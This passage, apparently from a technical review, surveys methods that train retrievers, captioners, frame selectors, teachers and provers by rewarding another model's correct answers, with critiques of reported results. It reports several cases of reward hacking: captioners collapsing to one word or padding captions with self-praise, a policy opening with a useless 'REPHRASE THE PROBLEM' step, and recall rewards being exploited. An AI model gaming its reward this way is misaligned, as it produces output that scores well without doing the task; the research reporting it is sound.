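Agentic-R started as E5, so the fairest comparison is with E5. On seven question sets, Agentic-R raised the average exact-match score from 41.7% to 45.0% with its own agent. With two agents that took no part in training, it raised the averages from 41.7% to 43.6% and from 37.2% to 39.4%. The improvement may be larger with its own agent partly because the two had adapted to each other, but the other agents still got most of the benefit. Agents also made 10% to 15% fewer searches with Agentic-R than with a retriever trained by REPLUG's likelihood method. The REPLUG retriever scored slightly higher than E5 with two agents and lower with the third. Liu and colleagues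 suggest that scores from a single search and a fixed set of user questions do not fit the queries that an agent writes.

They also removed each score in turn after the first cycle. With both scores, the average was 42.3%, about 2.6 points above E5 with the same agent. It fell to 41.1% without correctness and to 40.6% without relevance. Relevance alone therefore improved on E5 by about 1.5 points, and correctness alone by about 0.9.

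One likely reason is that correctness is a noisy way to score a passage in the middle of a search. The agent can recover from a useless passage by searching again, or fail for reasons unrelated to the passage, and each passage gets only one try. But the relevance score requires a model ten times the agent's size, which is given the known final answer. The half-point difference between the two is small, so it is safer to conclude that each signal added something the other lacked.

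### DeSA rewards finding the answer first

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, argue more directly against relying on right answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to search and answer, rewarding only exact matches, and then examined how it searched. In 23.36% of its attempts, it answered without searching, repeated a query, or issued a malformed or meaningless one, all of which they call deficient searches. Those attempts ended in a right answer 20% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. Some of that gap may exist because hard questions lead to both repeated queries and wrong answers.

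Their alternative, DeSA, trains the same model in two stages. The first rewards *recall*, giving 1 if the retrieved text contains the known answer and 0 otherwise. The second rewards exact matches, as before. Deficient searches fell to 6.96%, and the search found the answer for 64.5% of questions, up from 59.5%. Average accuracy on seven question sets rose from 33.6% to 36.3% with the 3B model, and from 39.6% to 41.8% with a 7B model. More than half of the 3B model's average gain comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, and its accuracy on Natural Questions fell by about two points.

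This is evidence against training one model to search and answer using only a reward for right answers, but it is much weaker evidence against rewarding a separate searcher. A model that does both jobs can earn the reward by remembering the answer and skipping the search, which is one of the three deficient behaviours. s3's searcher can't do this, because every attempt starts with a search and a different model answers. The answering model could still answer from memory, but s3's question filter removes many of the questions where it would. Wang and colleagues did not compare DeSA with s3 or any other system that trains a separate searcher for a frozen answering model.

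Their own results also complicate the case against rewarding right answers. The rate of deficient searches fell from 14.60% after the recall stage to 6.96% during the second stage, when exact match was the only reward. Recall also rose by another two points. So rewarding right answers improved the searching of a model that already searched reasonably well. The problem may lie at the start of training, when a model that searches badly gets few rewards that depend on its searches.

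The order of the rewards seems to matter too. Giving recall and exact match equal weight from the start produced an average of 35.0%, roughly midway between exact match alone and the two-stage version. Adding a penalty for deficient searches to the first stage lowered the final average to 34.7%.

Recall can also mislead as a proxy. When the first stage continued past about 50 steps, recall kept rising while exact-match accuracy collapsed. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model exploiting the recall reward at the expense of right answers. But the model may have got worse at answering, which that stage doesn't reward, rather than at finding evidence. Passing its search results to a frozen answering model would distinguish the two explanations. Wang and colleagues recommend switching to the second stage just before accuracy starts to fall.

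### Selectors compared on the same passages

The systems above differ in their search engines, their models and how many documents they pass on. *LODESTAR* (Hsu, Ko and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these differences. Every method in its main comparison had to choose one of the same ten passages, and the same frozen model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered from it. The test covered 5,008 questions from five datasets.

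Three of the methods were trained selectors, all using the same 1,939 questions. GainRAG is the closest to the method described here, because it is a small ranking model that learns to predict how much each passage helps with the known answer, as scored from a language model's probabilities. MBA-RAG learns by trial and error which position in the search results to choose, but reads only the question. CRITIC-R1 reads the draft answer generated from each passage and learns to match a teacher's judgement of that answer.

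They also tested a rule that requires no training. The answering model reads each passage separately, and the rule keeps the answer with the lowest *entropy*, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Low entropy means the model is confident. The scores below are average F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the known one.

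| How the passage was chosen | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 32.7 |
| CRITIC-R1 | 46.3 |
| Search engine's top result | 47.7 |
| MBA-RAG | 47.7 |
| GainRAG | 49.5 |
| Lowest entropy, untrained | 51.5 |
| LODESTAR | 53.4 |
| Best of the ten, in hindsight | 72.9 |

Only GainRAG beat the search engine's top result, and the untrained rule beat GainRAG. MBA-RAG had exactly the same F1 as the top result on four of the five datasets, so it seems to have learned to choose the first passage almost every time. It doesn't read the passages, so one can't expect it to do much better.

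These results are weaker evidence against trained selectors than they appear, because Hsu and colleagues adapted the methods to choosing a single passage and trained them on fewer than 2,000 questions. The entropy rule also runs the answering model on all ten passages before choosing, an advantage GainRAG lacks. The rule's success may also depend on the answering model, since it did not clearly beat the top result on Natural Questions with two Qwen models answering.

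The rule has a serious weakness because a misleading passage can make the answering model confidently wrong. Two judge models labelled 28.9% of the candidate passages misleading, but the rule chose a misleading one 30.3% of the time, slightly more often than random choice would. LODESTAR, Hsu and colleagues' own method, reduces this to 26.0% by adding a fixed sentence to the prompt that warns the passage may be about a similar but different subject. They used group-relative training to find the sentence, rewarding wordings that raised the answering model's entropy on misleading passages relative to supporting ones. The reward does not check any answers, but it still depends on correctness because a passage is labelled supporting only if the answering model gets the answer right from it.

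The last row of the table suggests that selection could improve a lot, but it overstates how much, because trying ten passages and keeping the best answer also benefits from lucky guesses. An alternative to selection is to train the answering model itself to use all ten passages. Hsu and colleagues did this with an existing method, CTRL-RAG, and the best version of the model scored 59.2. The score later fell to about 13 in the same training run, and the approach can't be used if the answering model must stay frozen.

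### Video frames

Choosing frames from a video is a similar problem with a larger search space. A model that can take in only eight frames from a 40-minute video may miss the few seconds that matter if the frames are evenly spaced.

ReFoCUS, the 2025 frame selector mentioned earlier, uses a separate video model's confidence as its reward. Suppose two sets of frames both lead that model to the right option on a multiple-choice question, but the model gives that option a probability of 0.9 with the first set and 0.4 with the second, slightly more than any wrong option. A right-or-wrong reward would score the sets equally, while ReFoCUS scores the first higher because the right option leads the wrong ones by more. But frames that raise the model's confidence do not necessarily show why the answer is right.

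*From Label Priors to Task Evidence* (2026) combines confidence in the right answer with human annotations. Its selector first learns from pairs of frames in which people marked one as more important. It gives each frame a score s, and training adjusts the scores so that

P(frame i beats frame j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))

is high when people preferred frame i. To choose a set, the selector draws one frame with probability proportional to exp(s), removes it, and draws again from the rest.

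In the second stage, a frozen video model reads the question and the chosen frames. The reward R is the logarithm of the probability it gives the right answer. Group-relative training raises this reward, with a penalty for moving away from the annotation-trained selector:

objective = average R − β × KL(selector, annotation-trained selector).

KL is the measure of mismatch introduced with REPLUG, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The paper calls the method Bayesian because the ideal selector under this objective chooses each set z with probability proportional to

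(probability under the annotation-trained selector) × p(right answer | z)^(1/β).

With β = 1 this is Bayes' rule, with the annotations as the prior and the answering model's response as the likelihood. Suppose the annotation-trained selector chooses set X 60% of the time and set Y 10% of the time, and the answering model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 with X and 0.9 with Y. At β = 1, the new selector is still twice as likely to choose X as Y (0.6 × 0.3 against 0.1 × 0.9). At β = 0.25, it is more than thirteen times as likely to choose Y as X.

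The training algorithm departs from this ideal by dividing by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences in reward but leaves the penalty unchanged. When the sampled sets are almost equally good, this has the same effect as a smaller β. The selector can then drift further from the annotations on the questions where the answering model provides the least useful training signal.

The table shows the percentage of right answers on three long-video benchmarks with Qwen2.5-VL-7B answering.

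| Frame selection | Frames | Video-MME | LongVideoBench | MLVU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly spaced | 8 | 52.6 | 52.6 | 56.1 |
| Evenly spaced | 32 | 60.5 | 56.3 | 62.2 |
| F2C | 8 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.1 |
| Trained selector | 8 | 61.5 | 58.2 | 66.1 |

Eight frames from the trained selector did better than 32 evenly spaced ones on all three benchmarks. The advantage was clearest on Video-MME's longest videos, which average 41 minutes, with scores of 52.9% versus 49.2%. On short videos the two were about equal.

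F2C, the more demanding comparison, selects clips using CLIP, a model that measures how well images match text, and does not train on an answering model's responses. It matched the trained selector on Video-MME, scored slightly higher on LongVideoBench and scored three points lower on MLVU. Good frame selection helps, but these results do not show that it requires a reward from an answering model. The trained selector's scores also reflect both its annotations and its reward, and only a comparison with the selector trained only on annotations can separate the two effects.

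*From Label Priors to Task Evidence* also reports that the selector, trained with one frozen video model, works with several others without retraining. This would be stronger evidence that the selector had found generally useful frames if it had learned only from an answering model. But it also learned from human annotations, and a selector trained on those alone might transfer just as well. A more informative measure is how much the second stage improves the answers of a held-out model.

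## Does the method work when the evidence is written?

Rewarding a captioner based on whether another model answers correctly from its captions makes the captions cover much more of an image, but does little to keep out false details. One group reports that a small model trained this way to write explanations produces better teaching material than much larger models do. A later study of reasoning written with the answer already known is a reason to check what students learn from such text.

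### How CapRL scores a caption

CapRL, the captioning system of Xing and colleagues, trains Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that can read images. The answering model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reads only text, so it has to rely on the caption or guess. Training works like this:

1. The captioner receives an image and an instruction to describe it, and writes several captions.
2. For each caption, a program draws N multiple-choice questions about the image and shuffles the answer options every time.
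3. The answering model reads the caption and one question at a time, and picks an option.
4. The caption's reward is the number of right answers divided by N.

Group-relative training then compares the captions of the same image. The captioner never sees the questions.

Shuffling the options matters because a language model may prefer, for example, the first option regardless of the caption. A single answer per caption therefore gives a noisy reward, but it still produced most of the improvement. On five benchmarks, the untrained captioner averaged 40.6%. Training raised this to 47.3% with N = 1 and 48.4% with N = 4, and N = 8 gave no further gain. The number of questions written for each image mattered even less, with one question giving 48.0% and three giving 48.5%. This is probably because the captioner can't tell which question will come up, so even one question per image rewards thorough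 description.

The questions themselves came from a much larger vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which wrote five for each image. Some of these are useless for scoring captions. A model can usually answer "What colour is the banana?" without a caption, and a question with a wrong answer key punishes good captions. Xing and colleagues therefore kept a question q with answer a only if a filtering model V, here the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, met two conditions:

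V(q, image) = a and V(q) ≠ a.

V answered each question four times with the image and four times without it, and a question was kept if accuracy was high with the image and low without it. About 75,000 images remained.

To test the filter, Xing and colleagues trained one captioner on 20,000 examples with questions that passed it and another on 20,000 with questions it discarded. The second scored only 1.1 points lower on average. The researchers point out that the filter was strict, so many discarded questions were only slightly guessable. The filter helps, but most of the improvement doesn't depend on it. On InfoVQA, a benchmark of questions about infographics, the captioner trained on discarded questions rose from 40.2% before training to 58.9%.

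### Two judges that failed

The main caption test uses Prism, in which one model describes each image and a text-only model answers benchmark questions from the description. Xing and colleagues used it to compare CapRL with two captioners that they trained from the same starting model but rewarded with a judge's rating. The table gives the average over eleven benchmarks.

| Captioner | Average accuracy (%) |
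| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 39.9 |
| Trained with UnifiedReward as judge | 38.4 |
| Trained with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 42.5 |
| Trained with CapRL | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 48.3 |

CapRL training brought a 3-billion-parameter captioner level with one 24 times its size that had not been trained this way. About two-thirds of the gain came from four benchmarks of charts and infographics, where a caption can list the numbers and labels. The captioner gained less than a point on MATH-Vision, a set of competition maths problems with diagrams.

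The two judges failed in opposite ways. UnifiedReward, a model trained to rate images and text, preferred short captions. Xing and colleagues blame its training data, which included many brief captions that name only the main objects. The captioner's captions shrank throughout its own training until it wrote only ":description". The 38.4% in the table must come from before that point, because it includes 54.9% on chart questions, which no model could answer from that one word.

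Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave higher ratings to longer captions. The captioner trained on those ratings learned to pad its captions with material unrelated to the image, including repeated claims that the caption was of high quality. The trained captioner still did better than the untrained model.

Xing and colleagues conclude that judge rewards of this kind are fundamentally unreliable, but tests of two 3-billion-parameter judges are not enough to establish that. A judge did less harm in their later work on video, where a captioner rewarded by a 4-billion-parameter judge rose from 41.2% to 44.7%, more than half of the improvement that question answering produced. Answer-based rewards have beaten small judges every time these researchers compared them, but they did not try a strong judge in these experiments.

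### Did the captions improve, or only the test score?

The answering model in the caption test was a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the same model that supplied the reward. Some of the rise from 39.9% to 48.3% could therefore come from captions that suit this model in particular.

A more independent check uses the captions for their usual purpose, which is training models that read images. Xing and colleagues used CapRL to write new captions for the images in an existing collection, ShareGPT4V-1M. They then trained one model on the new captions and an otherwise identical model on the originals. Over twelve benchmarks, the model trained on the new captions averaged 58.7%, the one trained on the originals 56.7%, and one that skipped this stage of training 55.5%. With the images of a second collection, DenseFusion-1M, the averages were 59.9% for the new captions and 57.1% for the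 originals. These models look at the images themselves when they answer, so the captions can help only through what the models learned from them in training.

Part of the two-point advantage in this check may come from using a different captioner rather than from the reward. Other systems wrote the original captions, and Xing and colleagues did not train a model on captions from the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for comparison.

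Two further tests compare the captioner before and after training without using the reward's answering model. A follow-up, *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), scored captions with HAT, a benchmark that uses GPT-based judging and matching algorithms. The coverage score rose from 59.3 to 73.7, and the factuality score from 79.3 to 80.5. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, to compare captions in pairs. On a scale where zero means winning as often as losing, the captioner scored −6.9 before CapRL training and 17.6 after it.

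Together, these results make it hard to attribute the improvement to the quirks of one answering model. They also show that base models are improving quickly. In the same pairwise test, the newer and smaller Qwen3-VL-2B scored 41.4 without any CapRL training.

### CapRL++ extends the reward to video

A video caption also has to convey when things happen. For CapRL++, Yang and colleagues added questions such as "At what timestamp does the man first open the blue door?" and gave each caption the reward

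reward = accuracy + α × format + β × length,

where α and β are fixed weights. The format term checks that timestamps are valid and in chronological order. The length term is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls steadily to 0 at 3,072.

The length term counters an incentive to write long captions. Because the questions are hidden, any extra detail might help with one of them, and the accuracy reward doesn't penalize length. Without the length term, captions kept growing during training, and the system had to cut off more than 30% of them for being too long. With it, captions were shorter and performed about as well.

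Yang and colleagues trained the captioner on images first and then on short videos, so it could learn to describe a scene before it had to follow events. Training in this order averaged 26.1% on three video benchmarks, compared with 25.0% for training on video alone. It also did slightly better on images than training on images alone.

Training raised Qwen3-VL-4B's average on the video version of the caption test from 41.2% to 47.5%. The 235-billion-parameter model in the same series scored 46.0% without this training. The largest relative gain was in locating events in time, where the score rose from 10.4 to 21.4. Nearly all the training clips were under 30 seconds, but the captions also improved on videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

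The training-data test gave similar results. A 4-billion-parameter video model trained on the CapRL++ captions averaged 45.9% over eight benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for the same model trained on GPT-4o's captions of the same videos. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 50.2% and 43.9%. But about 80% of the smaller model's advantage came from three benchmarks that test whether a model can identify when an event occurs, and the CapRL++ captions contain explicit timestamps. Adding timestamps to captions some other way might give much of the same benefit. On the other five benchmarks, the advantage averaged two points, close to what CapRL achieved on images.

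Yang and colleagues also tried the idea in reverse. An image generator received a prompt, and a vision model had to answer questions about the prompt from the generated image alone. After training, the generator FLUX.1-dev's score rose from 59.9 to 71.8 on UniGenBench, a test of how well images follow their prompts. The training prompts were expanded versions of the benchmark's prompts, so the result is little evidence of improvement on unfamiliar ones.

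### More complete captions, with more mistakes

CapRL++ produced captions that covered more details, but the references supported a smaller share of the captions' statements. On Dream-1K, which compares a video caption with a detailed reference, the share of reference details that the caption mentions rose from 33.4% to 45.4%, while the share of the caption's statements that the reference supports fell from 89.4% to 82.3%. On the objects part of another benchmark, CaReBench, coverage rose from 29.9% to 54.8% and the share of supported statements fell from 80.3% to 70.6%. Yang and colleagues say that some of the unsupported statements are true details that the reference leaves out, but they acknowledge that longer captions also bring occasional hallucinations.

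This would happen because an invented detail, like the wrong river in the Iron Bridge passage, doesn't lower the reward unless a question touches on it. Tang and colleagues report that with a CapRL-style reward, captions became markedly less correct late in training while the reward kept rising.

Their remedy adds a second reward. A program splits each caption into separate claims, and a model that can see the image rates how well the image supports each one:

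reward = α × completeness + (1 − α) × correctness.

Completeness is the share of questions that a model answers correctly from the caption, as in CapRL, and α sets the balance. Training again uses a judge, but the judge checks individual facts instead of rating a whole caption. This training raised Qwen3-VL-2B's score in the pairwise test from 41.4 to 46.4. Tang and colleagues also drew their questions from several vision models, because questions from one model may all miss the same parts of an image.

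### Vision-SR1 uses one model for both jobs

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, dispensed with the separate answering model. Their aim was to stop vision models from answering out of general knowledge without really looking at the image. Each training example involves two passes through the same model:

1. The model sees the image and the question. It writes a description meant to contain everything needed for the answer, then reasons and answers.
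2. The model sees only the question and its own description, and answers again.

A right answer in the first pass earns an answer reward, and a right answer in the second earns a description reward. Training computes a separate advantage for each reward and combines the two updates with equal weight. This adds little computation because there is no other model to run. Twenty steps of training a 7-billion-parameter model took about 13 hours instead of 10.5.

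Li and colleagues compared this with training on the answer reward alone, using the same 47,000 examples. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | Both rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

The description reward added 1.5 to 3.5 points. For the two Qwen models, rewarding right answers alone had already produced more than 85% of the total improvement.

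It is less certain whether the descriptions got better. Li and colleagues gave each description and question to a separate model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, and measured the share of cases in which the original answer was right but Gemini could not reach it from the description. They call this the language shortcut rate. When they added the description reward, the reported average fell from 10.4% to 9.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 10.1% to 9.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

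These reported averages don't match the plain averages of the seven benchmark figures beside them, perhaps because Li and colleagues weighted the benchmarks by size. The larger model's plain average is 8.7% both with and without the description reward. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real-world photographs, its rate rose from 10.8% to 13.4% with the reward. So the one check with a separate model is only weak evidence that the descriptions became more complete.

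When the answering model is not separate from the model that writes the descriptions, the descriptions may come to rely on signals that only this model understands, as in other joint training. The reward can also rise because the model has become better at answering from descriptions, even if the descriptions stay the same. Li and colleagues do not describe a filter like CapRL's for questions that the model can answer without the image.

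Vision-SR1 also writes its description with the question as input, so the description can include the answer, and the second pass can copy it. Hiding the question would prevent this, but using a separate answering model would not.

### Training a teacher that already knows the solution

Explanations of how to solve a problem usually come from a large model trained to solve problems. A smaller student model is then trained to imitate the large model's reasoning, a process called *distillation*. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, describes two drawbacks. Training a model to solve hard problems works only if it can already solve some of them, which limits the method to the most expensive models. The training also rewards the large model for reaching the solution, when the aim is to explain it to a student.

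Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, instead gave the teacher both the problem and its solution, and trained it only to explain how one leads to the other. The teacher is the evidence model, its explanation is the evidence, and the student is the answering model. In outline, the reward is

reward = log p(solution | problem, explanation) − λ × KL(teacher, student).

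The first term is a likelihood reward, so it can be informative even on problems that neither model could solve.

The second term keeps the explanation close to what the student would be likely to write. It compares the probabilities that the two models give to each word of the explanation, when the teacher is given the solution and the student is given only the problem. The penalty grows when the teacher writes words that the student gives a low probability, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

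Suppose the problem is how many zeros 130! ends in, and the answer is 32. The explanation "It is 32" makes the solution very probable, so it scores well on the first term. But a student who has seen only the problem would rarely begin that way, so it scores badly on the second. A better explanation is that each zero needs a factor of 5, that the 26 multiples of 5 up to 130 contribute one each, that the five multiples of 25 each contribute a second, and that 125 contributes a third. This also leads to 32, but by steps the student might have taken.

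After training the teacher, Cetin and colleagues placed each of its explanations where the student's own reasoning would normally go, followed by the solution, and trained students on the result. They report that the unedited explanations of a 7-billion-parameter teacher gave better results on competition and graduate-level problems than existing methods that collect and clean up the reasoning of much larger models. The explanations also worked for students larger than the teacher and for new kinds of task.

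This is a demanding test because the teacher is rewarded when an explanation helps a student that can read it, while the test measures whether a student trained on many explanations can solve new problems without one. The most impressive part of the result is that training with this reward led to success on the test. However, comparing a trained teacher with other teachers' data does not show how much of the benefit comes from the reward and how much from letting the teacher see the solution.

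### Can seeing the answer make an explanation worse?

One experiment suggests that reasoning written with the answer in view can seriously harm a model trained on it. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write out its reasoning on 935 maths problems, once from the problem alone and once with the answer shown and a request to reason towards it. They kept only reasoning that ended in the right answer, and trained a copy of the model on each set. They also tried other instructions with the answer still visible. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where the model scored 95.2% before this training.

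| How the model wrote its training text | Accuracy after training (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Without the answer | 95.1 |
| With the answer, told to reason towards it | 78.9 |
| With the answer, told to derive it first | 90.7 |
| With the answer, two more neutral instructions | 93.7 and 94.3 |

On 60 harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the gap between the first two versions was even larger, at 71.7% to 44.4%. Most of the loss came from the instruction to reason towards the answer, since having the answer in view lowered accuracy by only about a point. Length did not explain the loss, because accuracy stayed at 95.0% when Lee and colleagues cut the answer-free texts to match the shorter ones.

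The harmful texts tended to give the answer early and then justify it. A student that learns this pattern can't apply it to a new problem, because it doesn't yet know the answer. The trained model wrote longer reasoning and more often failed to finish. Lee and colleagues deleted the line where the answer first appeared from texts that gave it in their first fifth. This recovered 24.6 of the 29.8 points lost by training on the original texts. They found no loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science.

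In both studies the writer sees the answer and the student later has to work without it, so the finding is a concern for Cetin and colleagues' method. But Lee and colleagues only prompted their models, whereas Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher with a penalty for text the student would not expect. This penalty discourages unexplained early answers. Whether it is strong enough depends on λ, because the other half of the reward is higher for any text that makes the solution obvious.

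The studies also make different comparisons. Lee and colleagues compared answer-guided reasoning with correct reasoning that the same model wrote unaided. Cetin and colleagues compared their teacher with other ways of producing training data, mostly from larger models. The two results could therefore both hold. Another model that Lee and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, scored 79.6% before training, 82.4% after training on its answer-guided reasoning and 89.7% after training on its unaided reasoning, so the answer-guided data helped, but less than the unaided data did. For the hardest problems, though, a small teacher may be unable to produce correct reasoning unaided, and Cetin and colleagues designed their method for that case.

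The 2026 result is therefore best read as a warning about one way of using the answer. It leaves open whether a trained teacher avoids the problem, but Lee and colleagues provide a way to find out. Across eight models, the loss had a 0.96 correlation with how much more often a model stated the answer in the first fifth of its reasoning when it could see the answer than when it couldn't. Anyone with a trained teacher could make the same comparison on its explanations before training any students.

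## How strongly must the answering model react to the evidence?

An answering model's success can guide an evidence model only if that success depends on the evidence. Sensitivity measures this dependence for a given question:

sensitivity = accuracy(question, good evidence) − accuracy(question, poor evidence).

The evidence may have almost no effect on whether the answering model is correct. A strong model may remember the answer or work it out whatever evidence it receives, while a weak one may answer wrongly even with a perfect passage because it cannot use it.

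### What low sensitivity costs

Suppose the answering model is right with probability p₁ when the evidence is good and p₀ when it is poor, and a designer compares the two by collecting n answers for each. The gap p₁ − p₀ is twice its standard error when

n = 4[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

With that many answers, the good evidence comes out ahead about 98% of the time. Three invented answering models show how much n can vary:

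| Answering model | Accuracy with good evidence | Accuracy with poor evidence | Answers needed per evidence set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too strong | 0.92 | 0.88 | about 450 |
| Well matched | 0.80 | 0.30 | about 6 |
| Too weak | 0.27 | 0.25 | about 3,850 |

The formula squares the sensitivity, so halving the sensitivity means the comparison needs about four times as many answers. For a group of eight evidence sets, the well-matched model needs about 48 answers per question and the strong model about 3,600.

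Training doesn't require this much certainty about every question. Small preferences add up over thousands of questions, which is how CapRL could learn from a single answer per caption. But the strong model still needs about 75 times as many answers as the well-matched one to give equally clear information.

Collecting more answers also can't remove a bias. If some turn of phrase raises the strong model's accuracy by 0.05 regardless of the passage's content, and good evidence raises it by 0.04, training will favour the phrase. Rewarding the probability of the right answer has the same weakness, because it removes the sampling noise but leaves the effect of the evidence just as small.

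### Models too weak to use the evidence

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested models that react weakly to evidence, giving them questions they did not know along with a passage guaranteed to contain the answer. A model with 7 billion parameters matched the known answer 14.6% of the time, one with 1.5 billion did so 10.0% of the time, and one with 360 million never did. With ordinary search results, the 7-billion model scored 8.0%. Its sensitivity was therefore 6.6 points, which works out to about 180 answers per evidence set.

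These figures may make small models look worse than they are. Exact matching can reject correct answers written as full sentences, as it did for s3, and a passage can contain the answer without making clear that it answers the question. Llama 3.1-8B did much better with human-labelled passages in the study of model-specific usefulness, although that test also included questions the model already knew. The 14.6% is a reason for caution about hard questions, but weaker evidence about small models in general.

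*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* reports a pilot study on 200 ordinary questions. Search results lowered accuracy for all four models, by 11 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.5 points at 7 billion. So these models reacted to the passages, but they lost more right answers than they gained. A reward from such a model would mostly train the evidence model to avoid distracting the answering model.

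### Progress as measured by a separate prover

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) studied the same problem for steps in a maths solution. The model being trained, called the *policy* π, writes a solution one step at a time. A separate model, the *prover* μ, can take over after any step and try to finish. The steps correspond to the evidence, and the prover corresponds to the answering model.

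Let s be the problem and the steps so far, and a the next step. The theory uses three quantities:

- Q^μ(s, a) is the prover's chance of reaching the right answer after step a.
- V^μ(s) is its chance before that step.
- A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s) is the *progress* the step makes, known in reinforcement learning as its advantage.

The reward for a step adds this progress to the policy's own chance of success:

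reward = Q^π(s, a) + α × A^μ(s, a),

where α sets how much the prover counts.

When Setlur and colleagues rewarded Q^μ without subtracting V^μ, the policy learned to open its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". This step is useless, but it got a positive reward because a prover can still solve the problem after it. Subtracting V^μ reduces that reward to roughly zero. In theory, the subtraction makes no difference if training considers every possible next step, but real training samples only a few.

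A prover identical to the policy adds nothing, because ordinary reinforcement learning already uses the policy's own advantages. A very weak prover almost always fails and a very strong one succeeds from anywhere, so a step barely changes either prover's chance of success. Setlur and colleagues call the useful ones *complementary provers*. These separate the policy's good steps from its bad ones more sharply than the policy does, without differing too much from it on which steps are good.

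Their main theorem puts this in symbols. After one small update with learning rate γ, it says that the policy's chance of success rises by at least a constant times

γ × average over s of [Var(A^μ) + mean(A^π × A^μ)].

The variance and the mean are taken over the steps the policy might write next. The first term is large when the prover's results differ widely between those steps. If half the steps are good and half are poor, it equals a quarter of the squared sensitivity. The second term is positive when the same steps tend to help both the prover and the policy, and negative when steps that help one tend to hurt the other.

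The theorem needs correcting. The last lines of the printed proof have a minus sign before the second term, which contradicts the line above and the explanation in the text. An earlier line also reverses a sign, which affects the variance term. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write either of two first steps, and the prover always succeeds after one and never after the other. The variance is 0.25, so the formula predicts a sizeable improvement. But if the policy itself succeeds only once in a thousand attempts after the good step, writing that step slightly more often barely raises its success rate.

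Working out the same update directly gives an improvement proportional to

γ × average over s of [Var(A^π) + α × mean(A^π × A^μ)].

The first term is what the policy learns from its own success, and the second is what the prover contributes. The second term is large only if the prover both separates the steps and agrees with the policy, so the practical advice still holds, but a prover that merely separates the steps doesn't guarantee an immediate gain. For a policy that rarely succeeds, most of the benefit has to come later, once it has learned to finish from the steps the prover favours. This fits Setlur and colleagues' view that the main benefit is better exploration.

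### Why a weaker prover can help

Neither formula includes the prover's overall ability. Suppose a policy solves 80% of its problems. A strong prover might succeed 97% of the time after a good step and 95% after a poor one, while a weak prover succeeds 50% and 10% of the time. The weak prover would rarely solve a problem that the policy can't, but it separates the steps far better. The prover's ability doesn't limit what the policy can learn, because the policy doesn't imitate the prover and is still rewarded for its own success.

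The simplest way to vary a prover's strength is to let the policy make K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability Q, this "best of K" prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. For a poor step with Q = 0.10 and a good one with Q = 0.30, the gap first widens and then closes:

| Prover | Success after the poor step | Success after the good step | Gap |
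| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Such a prover always ranks steps in the same order as the policy's own chances of success, so it changes how large the differences between steps look but adds no information about which step is better.

### What the prover experiments found

Setlur and colleagues began with a toy task in which they could estimate every probability very accurately. A small network had to produce a ten-token sequence containing a hidden pattern. A single number set the prover's strength, and the network itself started at a strength of 5. With a prover of strength 10, the network reached 100% accuracy in 350 training steps, while training only on final success was ineffective. Provers helped only if their strength was between about 8 and 15. Outside that range, almost no step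 registered as progress.

They then turned to competition maths with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Running a prover after every step would take too long, so they trained a *verifier*, another model that predicts the progress. For each policy, they trained the verifier on data from over 300,000 partial solutions, with about 20 attempts to finish each one. That makes about six million attempts per policy, so a dense reward of this kind takes a lot of compute.

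The first maths experiments used the verifier to guide a search over possible next steps. This was over 8% more accurate than writing complete solutions and picking the one that a verifier of final answers rated highest. For the 2-billion-parameter policy, the best-of-4 prover did better than the best-of-2 or best-of-32 prover. The experiments also tried each of the three models as a prover for each policy. The 9-billion model was best for the 2-billion and 27-billion policies, and the 27-billion model was best for the 9-billion policy.

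In reinforcement learning, adding the progress reward improved accuracy by more than 7% over rewarding final answers alone, for both the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter policies. It also used training samples five to six times as efficiently. The original 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies, although both became stronger than it within a few updates.

These results are good evidence that the strongest prover isn't always the best one. It is less clear which prover to choose, since the 2-billion policy did best with the 9-billion prover in search and with the 2-billion prover in reinforcement learning. In some cases, a weaker prover may have won only because it was a different model from the policy. For the 27-billion policy, the only provers tested were the policy itself and two smaller models. A better test would be to calculate each prover's separation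 and agreement in advance and check whether they predict which prover wins.

The prover also stayed fixed during training. A prover that suits the policy at the start may stop suiting it as the policy improves. Setlur and colleagues suggest training the two together, but say that how to do this is largely an open question.

### QAgent: a smaller answering model worked better

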